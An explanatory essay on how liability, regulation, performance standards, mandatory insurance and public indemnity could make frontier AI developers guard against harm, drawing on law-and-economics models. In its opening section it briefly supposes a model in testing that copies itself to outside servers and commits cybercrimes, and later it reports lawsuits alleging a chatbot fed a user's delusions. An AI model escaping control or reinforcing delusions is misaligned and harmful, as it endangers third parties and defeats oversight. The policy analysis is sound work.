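# Mandatory insurance, command-and-control rules, performance standards and tort law as ways to govern AI risk

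## Five ways to make AI developers guard against harm to others

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An accident with one of these models could injure people who never bought or used it, and the damages could exceed everything the company owns. Lawmakers can respond in at least five ways. They can rely on lawsuits, prescribe particular precautions, set a required level of safety and let developers decide how to reach it, require developers to buy liability insurance, or charge them a fee and have the government take over their liability for a disaster.

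All five address the same imbalance. A developer that trains a more capable model collects much of the gain as revenue, while strangers bear much of the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a model still in testing that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before its developer catches it and shuts it down. The victims may never have dealt with the developer. Unless the law makes the developer prevent such losses or pay for them, it has a commercial reason to spend too little on avoiding them. According to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, developers who can leave these costs to others will also tend to produce innovations of less net value to society.

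### Care, activity and the people at risk

Economists who study accidents distinguish between care and activity level. Care is what a developer spends on making harm less likely or less severe, for instance by testing a model for dangerous abilities or securing its servers. Activity level is how much risky activity it undertakes, such as the number of large training runs. For drivers, care is how cautiously they drive and activity level is how many miles they cover. A developer could take every sensible precaution on each run and still make too many runs, because some risk remains each time. It can also spend too much on care, since past some point another million dollars of testing prevents less than a million dollars of expected harm.

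How much pressure the law needs to add depends on who gets hurt. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) considers the case where the victims are a company's own customers. If buyers know exactly how dangerous each company's product is, they add the expected loss to the price when they compare products. The company that takes the right amount of care can then make the best offer, so no lawsuits are necessary. If buyers know only the average risk across the industry, a careful company cannot charge more for its care, and without liability no company takes any. If buyers also underestimate the average, they buy too much of the product. Customer demand therefore encourages care only to the extent that customers know each company's risks. A business that uses an AI model every day will learn how often it makes small mistakes, but probably little about failures that might happen once in a decade.

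Third parties lack even this influence. The owner of a car damaged by a company's truck was never the company's customer and has no purchases to withhold. Third parties also have no contract with an AI developer in which to bargain over the risk. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, would give developers, users and intermediaries wide freedom to divide liability among themselves by agreement, except liability for harm to third parties.

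Trout's 2025 article sorts accidents by whether the victims are customers or third parties and by size, with losses above $100 million counting as large. Faulty advice that does a user minor harm is a small customer accident, and a model that reproduces an outsider's copyrighted material causes a small third-party accident. His example of a large customer accident is a coding agent that introduces a bug into a client's core technology platform, causing widespread shutdowns. This example blurs the boundary between the two categories, since many of the people cut off would be the client's customers and have no relationship with the developer. Trout's review of the economic literature finds that when customers are the victims, markets provide some of the pressure on developers that the law would otherwise have to provide. The law is needed most for large third-party accidents.

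### When someone else bears the loss

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages that a court could award. Its owners can lose no more than the company, so a loss of ten times its value gives them no more reason to take care than a loss that just bankrupts it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* illustrates this with an AI system that kills one million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the company would have no financial reason to care whether the harm grew larger. Shavell (2008), in a dictionary entry also titled *Liability for Accidents*, notes that such a company has too strong an incentive to engage in the risky activity at all, as well as too little incentive to take care.

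Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the loss. Trout's 2025 article considers a loss of $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. Smaller startups probably could not, and for OpenAI and Anthropic it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. The assessment of Anthropic is already out of date, because the company sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A catastrophe could also cost more than the $20 billion that insurers would cover. In Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers who specialise in AI said the biggest companies' potential liabilities already run to tens of billions of dollars, perhaps hundreds.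 Their estimate calls for some caution because they have cover to sell.

Moral hazard is the fall in care that follows when someone else bears the loss. Insurance is the textbook cause, because a developer with full cover at a fixed premium gains little by preventing a claim. Fear of this effect delayed the sale of liability insurance for decades in many countries, and the Soviet Union did not allow such insurance. Shavell's analysis suggests the effect is smaller. If an insurer can observe care, it can lower the premium as care rises, which gives the company as much reason to be careful as if it were uninsured. If the insurer cannot observe care, companies will typically buy only partial cover, so they still bear some of the loss and have some incentive to prevent it. Governments can also cause moral hazard, because a company that expects a public bailout after a disaster has less to fear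 from one, and governments find it hard to promise convincingly that they will refuse.

### The five regimes

The regimes differ in who decides how much care is enough, whether they put pressure on developers before or after harm occurs, who has to know the risk, and what happens if the developer cannot pay.

Tort law lets injured people sue those who harmed them for damages. A state that relies on it alone waits until someone is harmed and sues, though the prospect of a lawsuit can influence a developer much earlier. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable, so the court must understand both the risk and the cost of reducing it. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The court needs to establish only the harm and its cause, and the developer, which usually knows its own models best, decides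 how much care to take by weighing precautions against expected damages. In Shavell's basic model, both rules produce the right amount of care, but only strict liability also restrains the amount of activity. A developer that meets the negligence standard pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so each extra training run costs it less than it costs society. Courts nevertheless usually apply negligence and reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Under either rule, if a developer cannot pay the full damages, its victims bear the rest of the loss.

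A command-and-control rule requires or forbids specific actions by a developer, and officials enforce it whether or not harm occurs. The regulator chooses the methods, materials and processes (*Types of Regulation*, The Regulatory Review, 2016), so it has to know both the risk and which precautions work. In older industries, such a rule might require a particular type of valve or an inspection at fixed intervals. For AI, it might require a licence before a large training run, or specified security measures around a model. The developer's wealth matters much less than in a lawsuit, because the duty applies before there are any damages to pay.

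Under a performance standard, the regulator sets the result a developer must achieve and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. For example, a building code can require that everyone be able to get out within a set time without specifying where the stairs go. This approach also puts pressure on developers before harm occurs, provided that somebody can test for the result in advance. The regulator no longer needs to know the best precaution, but it must know which measurable result corresponds to an acceptable risk, and for a new kind of AI model this may be harder to know. A developer's inability to pay damages does not weaken the standard as long as the regulator can keep a model that fails the test off the market.

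People don't use the labels for such rules consistently. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts rules by whether they command a means or an end, and by whether they address one contributor to a problem or the whole problem. A duty to analyse one's own risks and run a safety management programme, usually called management-based regulation, counts there as a rule about means because it prescribes how a company must manage itself. Some professionals call the same duty performance-based. Tort liability counts as a rule about ends that addresses the whole problem, since it requires a company to avoid the accident or pay for it. Strict liability and a performance standard therefore both leave the means to the developer, but officials look at the accident itself under strict liability and at a test passed beforehand under a performance standard.

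Compulsory liability insurance builds on tort law. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm, and a liability insurer agrees by contract to pay on the liable party's behalf. Weil and Arnold reject the idea that insurance alone could make companies bear the costs they cause. They are right, because a company with no duty to pay has little to insure. Trout's 2025 article explains that the purchase has to be compulsory because a company gains nothing by insuring against damages it could never be made to pay. Under a mandate, the state requires developers to hold cover, and insurers assess how careful each developer is and set the premium and conditions accordingly. To do this, they need to know the risk well enough to price it. The premium puts pressure on the developer before any harm occurs, and after an accident the insurer pays the victims up to the policy limit. Above that limit, the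 judgment-proof problem returns.

The fifth regime is a compulsory public indemnity, in which the government takes over a developer's liability for a disaster in return for a fee. It resembles insurance, but a government can take on much larger losses than a private insurer, which has to refuse any that could bankrupt it. The United States indemnified the operators of nuclear power plants and set the fee by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so running a plant more safely did not lower the fee. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes charging a fee for each training run based on its estimated risk. A survey of experts, including developers, would supply the probabilities, and a government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, so no single body would have to assess the whole risk. Trout prefers this to reinsurance, in which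 the state would cover the insurers, because the developer would pay the fee directly. Since the fee is due before any harm occurs, the developer has to pay for risking even a disaster whose damages it could never cover. Compensation is less certain. Trout concedes that a threat to human survival would leave governments unable to pay damages too, and against such a threat the fee could work only as a tax on risk.

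### Where the comparison comes from

Trout's work raises the question of how these regimes compare but leaves it open. In his 2024 paper, he distinguishes the indemnity scheme from command-and-control regulation, performance-based regulation and reliance on tort law alone, and argues that it would be cheaper, more responsive to new information and better at protecting the public. But the only alternative he examines at any length is a proposal to use punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss. In his 2025 article, which defends private insurance as a regulatory tool, he says he cannot offer an in-depth comparison with command-and-control methods such as licensing or direct supervision. He briefly argues for insurance over other market-based schemes because it is a mature industry with experienced firms and well-understood regulation. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence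 Underwriting Company, an AI insurance startup, though he states that the company did not fund the research. He does not offer either scheme as a full replacement for regulation. In the 2024 paper, he expects the survey and the fees to produce better knowledge of the risks, which regulators could later use to write better rules.

Shavell's 2008 law and economics entry compares liability with regulation. Liability uses what victims know about how the harm happened, and it costs little to administer when no harm occurs. Regulation works better when only the state can detect dangerous conduct, or when the injurer has too few assets to pay for the harm. Neither case describes frontier AI neatly, because a single developer may cause small harms that it can easily pay for and also risk enormous ones that it cannot.

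### What exists in December 2026

In the United States, only tort law applies to all frontier developers, and Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* describes liability for frontier AI development as unresolved. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill written for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, would impose strict liability specifically for catastrophic AI harm.

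Prescriptive rules are piecemeal. California requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards, with penalties capped at $1 million, according to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, although the federal government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Federal testing duties, compulsory independent audits and a statutory duty of care are still proposals. Six AI and chip companies signed safety commitments at the White House in September, but these are voluntary and non-binding, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*.

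Some developers buy insurance voluntarily. Munich Re, a reinsurer, offers cover of up to $50 million for errors by AI models, which is small compared with the liabilities in question. Compulsory cover for catastrophes and the public indemnity are still proposals. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect that covering the largest risks will require purpose-built institutions, possibly including an insurer owned by the developers and a government backstop.

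## What decides which regime works better

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) proposes four tests for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), gives the example of a man who chops down a tree in his garden and hits his neighbour's garage. Lawsuits work well in this case because he knows more about the tree than any official could, he can probably pay for the repair, and his neighbour knows whom to sue. They work less well for asbestos, because the damages can exceed a company's assets and a patient with lung cancer may be unable to show whether the workplace caused it.

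For frontier AI, the tests give conflicting results. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would choose regulation if they had to pick one regime, and would use tort law to fill gaps and support the rules. Weil (2024) argues for the reverse in a reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. The two papers disagree mostly about the first two tests.

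### Who knows more about the risk

Weil expects an agency writing detailed rules to make some too strict and others too lax, because developers know their own models best. He also points out that rules are good at spreading precautions that already work, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to look for new precautions. Van der Merwe and colleagues accept much of this. They expect large gaps in information and technical skill between regulators and developers, and they think courts can adapt to a new technology case by case while regulators fall behind. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that outside regulators may be unable to see risks in how companies deploy their systems.

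But a developer's knowledge only helps if it looks for dangers and judges them soundly. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that, under negligence, a developer may avoid investigating or documenting a risk because the records could later help victims prove their case. They also describe a "winner's curse", in which the companies that push ahead fastest tend to be those that believe their models are safest, whether or not they are right. Liability lets each company decide how careful to be based on its own estimate of the risk, so the most overconfident developer takes the least care. A rule that applies to every developer limits the damage from this overconfidence. Weil would instead require insurance, so that a more cautious company also has to agree to the risk. That may work, but it then depends on how well the insurer understands the risk.

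Courts need some knowledge too. Weil argues that a jury is better placed than a regulator because it rules on a specific failure that has already happened. This is true of small accidents, but it is less useful when the first serious accident could be the catastrophe. Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that judges and juries have the expertise to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, and note that many of the leading researchers who could advise them have close ties to the companies. As Weil says, strict liability avoids the question of reasonable care.

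Mistakes by courts also make verdicts unpredictable. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) show that this uncertainty discourages companies from entering a market or innovating, even when society would gain. Safety standards set in advance can reduce it. Their argument is strongest where an activity benefits society more than it benefits the company, which both sides of the AI debate think may be true of AI. Weil would rather subsidise the useful activity directly than reduce developers' liability for the harm they cause.

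### Whether the developer could pay

A developer's limited assets are only part of the problem. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability when the damages look enormous or have no clear end. A developer may therefore expect to pay less than it could afford.

Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deter harm on this scale. He proposes that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, so that developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe while they still have money. He acknowledges that current law generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and that the scheme fails if near misses are unlikely to come before the catastrophe. A proposal in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would instead make frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay. This would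 put the whole industry's assets behind each developer, though a large enough disaster could exceed those as well.

Direct regulation has the advantage when a company couldn't pay for the harm it causes, provided officials can enforce the rules. If a faulty answer costs a customer $50,000 and the company can cover the loss, inability to pay is not a reason to prefer regulation.

### Whether anyone would sue

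Someone who loses money to a thief may never learn that the thief used AI to steal the login details, let alone which company's model it was. Even when the victim knows, the developer can blame the thief, a company that modified the model, or the business that offered it to the public. Weil concedes that some harms, such as election interference, may not give any individual a claim a court would recognise. He adds the case of a company that publishes a model, which helps its rivals catch up and so pressures another company to be less careful. No court would make the first company pay for the second company's accident.

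Still, he expects victims to be able to trace harm from AI more easily than harm from climate change, where nobody can link a particular flood to a particular factory. That seems right for many accidents, especially when a developer loses control of its own model during testing. It is much less clear for misuse, because the person responsible has good reason to hide which tools they used.

Courts could make up for harms that never lead to a lawsuit by raising damages in the cases that do. If victims sue in only one case out of four, an award of four times the harm restores the developer's incentive to take care. But a company with $10 billion cannot pay $20 billion for a $5 billion loss, so a low chance of suit makes the judgment-proof problem worse.

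Lawsuits can also fail even when every victim sues and every defendant can pay. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) considers accidents that either of two parties could prevent. Suppose a developer could block a kind of cyberattack by its users, and a hospital could stop it by updating its network. A court can try to give the right incentive by placing the loss on whichever party could have prevented the attack at lower cost, but if neither knows the other's costs, neither can predict the verdict. Each also benefits from the other's precautions, so both do too little. A fine for breaking a safety rule avoids this problem because the offender pays it whether or not an attack happens. The paper assumes an ideal regulator that companies cannot influence, so its argument supports only good regulation.

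### What each system costs to run

Lawsuits usually cost less to administer than regulation. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, gives the example of a restaurant sprinkler system that costs $2,000 and cuts the chance of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, saving $3,000 in expected harm. If checking for sprinklers costs $500, a regulator that inspects every restaurant spends that amount on each one. A court applying the negligence rule checks only after a fire. Because restaurants install sprinklers to avoid liability, fires happen 1% of the time, and the average cost of checking is $5 per restaurant. Random inspections reduce the regulator's costs, but they remain higher than the court's because the regulator has to keep inspecting restaurants that comply.

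*Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* similarly concludes that lawsuits may be cheaper than writing and enforcing rules for very unlikely events. But some of these events would also bankrupt the company, and Shavell acknowledges that this problem, or the difficulty of proving causation, can outweigh the savings.

The cost of inspection matters least for frontier developers, because there are only a handful to inspect and the possible losses are very large. If an agency with a budget of $1 billion a year lowered the annual chance of a $900 billion disaster by one percentage point, it would prevent $9 billion of expected harm a year. Inspecting each of the thousands of businesses that use AI models would be harder to justify.

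### Shavell's model

Shavell's 1983 paper turns the first three tests into a mathematical model and leaves administrative cost aside. Each party chooses how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h, which differs from one party to another. The best outcome for society is the lowest total of care and expected harm:

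x + p(x)h

Care is at its efficient level when the last dollar spent on it prevents one dollar of expected harm. Parties that could do more harm should take more care.

Under strict liability, a party faces a different sum. Its victims sue with probability q, and it can pay no more than its assets, y. It therefore chooses the care that minimises:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

The term min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm, h, and the company's assets, y. If a company has $10 billion and could cause $50 billion of harm, and its victims would sue half the time, it takes as much care as if the harm were only $5 billion.

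The regulator has a different weakness. It can observe care, but it cannot tell how much harm each party could cause. It knows only how harm varies across the whole group, so it has to set one standard of care for everyone. Shavell proves five propositions about this situation:

1. Liability produces the right amount of care only if victims always sue and the party can pay in full. Otherwise the party takes too little care. Its care rises with the harm it could cause, but stops rising once that harm exceeds its assets.
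2. The best uniform standard is the care that would be ideal for a party posing the average harm. Safer parties then have to do too much, and more dangerous parties are allowed to do too little.
3. Regulation beats liability if lawsuits are unlikely enough, if assets are low enough, or if the parties are similar enough that one standard suits nearly all of them. Otherwise liability is better.
4. When a state uses both and liability still has a fair amount of force, the standard should be lower than it would be without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous parties above it. It should still exceed the ideal care of the safest party. If liability is very weak, the standard should be as high as under regulation alone, and nobody will exceed it. If liability works perfectly, no standard is necessary.
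5. Joint use therefore beats either tool alone when lawsuits have been weakened but still have a fair amount of force. Regulation alone does just as well when liability is very weak, and liability alone is best when it works perfectly.

Shavell illustrates this with parties that could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. The best uniform standard requires $86.12 of care. If each party has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, liability alone works better than that standard alone. Using both works better still, and the standard can then fall to $70, which affects only parties that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm. If each party has $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance of being sued, the standard alone works better than liability alone. The best standard to combine with liability is then $86.12 again, and adding liability doesn't make any party take more care.

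For the largest catastrophes, frontier AI probably belongs with the last case, since a developer could pay only a small part of the damages. But each party in the model can cause just one size of accident, while a real developer can cause many. Lawsuits may do little to prevent a pandemic and still give the same company good reason to prevent data leaks. They also compensate victims, which the model doesn't include as a benefit.

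The model also overstates what an AI regulator would know. Its regulator doesn't know how much harm each party could do, but knows exactly how much each dollar of care reduces the chance of an accident. Neither regulators nor developers know that about AI, although developers can learn more by running experiments on their own systems.

Shavell extends the model by splitting harm into two components. Each party knows the component that depends on its own circumstances, but only the regulator knows the other, which is the same for everyone. The regulator can't announce what it knows, perhaps because the information is too technical. If the hidden component is much larger than the parties expect, they take too little care even when they could pay in full for the harm, and regulation becomes more attractive. If it is much smaller, liability alone may make them careful enough. In Shavell's numerical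 version, the best standard alongside liability is $0 when the hidden component is $0, $70 when it is $10,000, and $81 when it is $20,000.

AI security may be a case of this kind. An intelligence agency could know how determined a foreign government is to steal a company's models but be unable to share the evidence. Weil prefers liability but accepts that some prescriptive rules and direct government help may be necessary here, because companies may not be able to defend themselves against attacks by states.

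### A worked example

The following example applies Shavell's model to frontier developers. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

The probability that a developer causes a disaster is p(x) = 0.04/(1 + x), where x is its spending on care. The chance is 4% if it spends nothing, 2% if it spends 1, and 1% if it spends 3. Five in eight developers could cause harm of 100, and the other three in eight could cause harm of 900. Each developer knows which kind it is, but the regulator knows only the proportions. Every developer has assets of 100, enough to pay for the smaller disaster but only a ninth of the larger one.

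The ideal amount of care is the x that minimises x + 0.04h/(1 + x). Another unit of care is worth buying as long as it prevents more than one unit of expected harm. The two are equal when 0.04h/(1 + x)² = 1, which gives:

x = √(0.04h) − 1

For a harm of 100, this is √4 − 1, or 1. For a harm of 900, it is √36 − 1, or 5.

| | Lower-harm developer | Higher-harm developer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
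| Share of developers | 5 in 8 | 3 in 8 | |
| Harm from a disaster | 100 | 900 | 400 |
| Ideal care | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Expected harm with ideal care | 2 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Social cost with ideal care | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| Social cost with no care | 4 | 36 | 16 |

Social cost is the cost of care plus expected harm. It averages 6 per developer if everyone takes ideal care and 16 if nobody takes any, so any regime could save at most 10 per developer. Nearly all of that saving comes from the higher-harm developers, because ideal care saves 25 for each of them and only 1 for each of the others. A regime that works well for most developers but badly for the higher-harm minority would therefore do poorly overall.

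The example holds the activity level fixed, so a developer cannot respond to liability by training fewer models. It also leaves out what insurers and regulators spend on checking developers, which would reduce the saving by different amounts under different regimes.

It also leaves out rivalry between developers. Trout describes a race for market share that gives companies a reason to neglect safety, and notes that competitors benefit from safety research without paying for it. Liability can either raise or lower safety spending in such a market, according to the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026). Making an AI provider liable for accidents encourages spending on safety directly, but it also lowers profits throughout the supply chain, which leaves less money for safety. In one version of the model, the provider passes the cost on through higher access fees, and safety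 spending does not change.

Finally, the example measures harm only in money. It treats a one-in-nine chance of losing 900 as no worse than a certain loss of 100. Many people would disagree if the 900 stood for deaths, and no payment could compensate for human extinction.

### Fees and fixed limits

Shavell's tests are mainly about whether to act before or after harm occurs. A government that acts beforehand must also choose between charging for risk and limiting it. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the standard analysis of that choice. One of its examples is air pollution, which a government can tax or cap. If officials knew all the costs and benefits, the two policies would produce the same result, because for any cap there is a tax that leads companies to the same level of pollution.

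The choice between a fee and a fixed limit matters when officials are unsure what safety costs. Suppose they charge developers a fee that rises with risk, and a new security measure turns out cheaper than expected. Developers will use more of it to reduce their fees. If it costs more than expected, they will use less of it and pay more in fees. Under a fixed limit, developers do just enough to comply, whatever that costs. A fee therefore keeps the price of safety predictable and lets the amount vary, while a limit does the opposite.

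Weitzman expresses the advantage of a fee over a limit as:

Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / 2(C″)²

Here σ² measures how uncertain officials are about the cost of an additional unit of safety. C″ is how quickly that cost rises as developers add safety. B″ is how quickly the benefit of an additional unit changes, and it is negative because each unit does less good than the last. If the cost of an additional unit rises faster than its benefit falls, Δ is positive and a fee is better. If the benefit falls faster, a limit is better. Greater uncertainty about costs increases the loss from choosing the wrong policy but doesn't change which policy is better. Uncertainty about benefits doesn't affect Δ unless it is linked to uncertainty about costs.

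A fee therefore suits risks where each additional unit does roughly the same harm as the last. Ending up slightly above or below the expected level then matters little, and society gains when developers adjust to what safety really costs. A limit suits cases where a small excess would do great harm. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight might attract the cheapest pilots, but it would be disastrous if too few came, so it would be better to order the flights, even at a higher cost.

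He also finds that fees do better when there are many producers with different costs, because those that can improve most cheaply do the most. Frontier AI has few developers, and they use similar technology, so this advantage is probably small. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, extends the original rule to jurisdictions whose pollution affects one another. Each government should still choose by comparing its own costs and benefits if the jurisdictions' uncertainties are independent. For AI, these uncertainties may not be independent, since a surprise about the cost of making models safe would affect developers everywhere.

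An indemnity fee and a risk-based insurance premium are both prices in Weitzman's sense, while a maximum failure rate is a limit. Shavell explains that liability differs from both because a court sets damages after the harm occurs, whereas officials have to set a tax before they know the harm.

Suppose a threshold separates ordinary accidents from catastrophes, in which people can no longer shut down a failing AI system and repair the damage. If officials knew roughly where the threshold was, Weitzman's argument would strongly favour a fixed limit below it. With a fee, developers might cross the threshold because safety had turned out to be more expensive than officials expected.

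If nobody knows where the threshold is, the case for a limit is weaker. Each increase in capability then adds some chance of crossing it, so expected harm may rise gradually rather than jump, and a fee could work reasonably well. But Weitzman's formula assumes fairly small uncertainty and smooth curves, and a possible catastrophe fits neither assumption well. He also observes that a badly chosen price can be disastrous in more situations than a badly chosen quantity, which is a reason for caution about fees. His argument is compatible with using both, with a fee for ordinary risks and a firm limit where catastrophe seems plausible.

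Regulators need something to measure under either instrument. Weil doubts that a tax on AI risk would be practical, because it is much harder to see how a developer's actions affect the risk than how a tonne of carbon dioxide affects the climate. Compliance with a limit is sometimes easier to check. Weitzman notes that it can be almost impossible to measure how much pollution seeps from an open-pit mine, but fairly simple to check that the mine has installed the required equipment. Inspectors could similarly check whether a developer has protected its models against theft without calculating the remaining risk.

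A limit on risk itself is harder to apply than a limit on the computing power used to train a model, which is relatively easy to measure. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk and so require evaluation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) supports that use but calls computing power a very imperfect proxy for risk, and argues that it should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. A cap could block a harmless model trained with a lot of computing power while allowing a dangerous one trained with less.

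## Relying on lawsuits alone

The threat of lawsuits will make a developer careful enough only if harm reliably leads to payment. The harm must be of a kind for which courts award damages, and the victim must trace it to a particular model and decide to sue. The court must find that the developer owed the victim a legal duty, and the victim must prove that the developer breached it. The case must end in a judgment or a comparable settlement, and the developer must have enough money to pay.

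Even if each of these seven steps succeeded nine times in ten, victims would collect damages in fewer than half of all cases.

### From accident to payment

The general duty to take care covers physical injury and property damage, but it covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the resulting gap a remedial black hole. For example, a developer might carelessly release an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. If a human employee had committed the fraud, the customer could sue the employer. But a model is not a legal person and cannot commit fraud, and the developer has no duty under negligence law to prevent a purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a duty to guard against model behavior that would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it.

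Under negligence, the victim must trace the harm to a model and also show that it would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. If a developer skipped some safety tests and its model later gave someone dangerous advice, the victim has to show that the tests would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. Weil expects this requirement to defeat many claims, because nobody can trace causes through the inside of a model. Ramakrishnan answers that courts have often relaxed the requirement when it would have shut out a whole class of deserving victims, such as people harmed by asbestos. In 1998, an American federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

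Lawsuits work best when there is a record of how the model was used. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep such records, but one that publishes the model for anyone to download cannot. Victims of a cyberattack will then find it harder to prove which model the attacker used. Lawsuits can therefore give a developer a reason to publish its model, even though that is the riskier form of release.

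People who never used a model do sometimes sue. In August 2025 a former technology worker killed his mother and then himself, after ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had allegedly supported his belief that she was spying on him. Both estates sued, in different courts. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the two cases continue side by side, partly because whether ChatGPT caused harm to a third party is a different question from whether it caused self-harm. Another complaint from that month comes from a woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to write humiliating psychological reports about her. She says that OpenAI's safety system had shut down his account, that an employee restored it the next day, and that the company took no action after she reported him (The Volokh Conspiracy's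 *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces the allegations). The victim of an anonymous cyberattack usually would not know, as she did, that a chatbot was involved and who had made it.

Suing is even harder across a national border. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He did not sue, but if he had, a court would first have had to decide which country's law applied. If a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not.

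The developer's duty is least certain when a criminal misuses its model. Courts tend to treat a crime the developer could not have foreseen as breaking the link between the developer and the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that AI companies have publicly acknowledged the danger of serious misuse, so they may struggle to call it unforeseeable. However, some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from liability for foreseeable shootings, because they thought such liability would be bad for society or too hard to administer. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information.

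Proving negligence is expensive, and the experts who could explain a developer's safety work to a jury often depend on developers for access to their models. Ramakrishnan would let juries infer negligence from certain AI behaviour alone, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to commit suicide. Courts already allow this inference for accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone has been negligent. This proposal would make suing cheaper and should help victims obtain larger settlements.

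Most claims settle, and those that reach a final judgment can take years or decades. In one of the first major chatbot cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the parties settled before the court decided whether the company was at fault. A settlement compensates the victim, but other developers learn little from it about how careful they have to be. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that slow litigation still has some deterrent effect, because companies want to avoid years of it.

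Finally, a developer may be unable to pay the damages it owes, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. Ramakrishnan identifies a further danger between an accident and the verdict. A developer that expects the damages to bankrupt it has little to lose from a second accident, so it may rush out a more powerful model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Three kinds of liability

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. To decide whether a developer took reasonable care, a court would consider expert opinion, industry practice and any safety rules the developer had broken. Industry practice in AI is still young, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks this makes it premature to rely on tort law, according to Weil's reply to him, *The Case for AI Liability* (2025).

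Weil thinks negligence covers too little. A court hearing a road accident case considers whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. If a developer does all the standard tests and someone then gets around the model's safeguards to run a huge scam, the developer will probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail.

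Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a court could find it careless to release a dangerous model at all. Pennsylvania's highest court has said that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In an English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, a judge said that people should not play cricket on a ground where it creates a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Each argued instead that it had taken reasonable precautions. He is more convincing about the release of an obviously dangerous model. But Weil's point still holds for the amount of activity, since it is hard to imagine a jury finding a developer negligent for doing a twelfth training run in a year.

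Product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute defective products. Victims do not have to prove carelessness for some defects, but for others courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits, much as they would under negligence. Whether an AI model counts as a product is still unsettled. In *Garcia*, a federal trial court let product claims against a chatbot company go ahead in May 2025. Ramakrishnan reads the decision as holding that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open.

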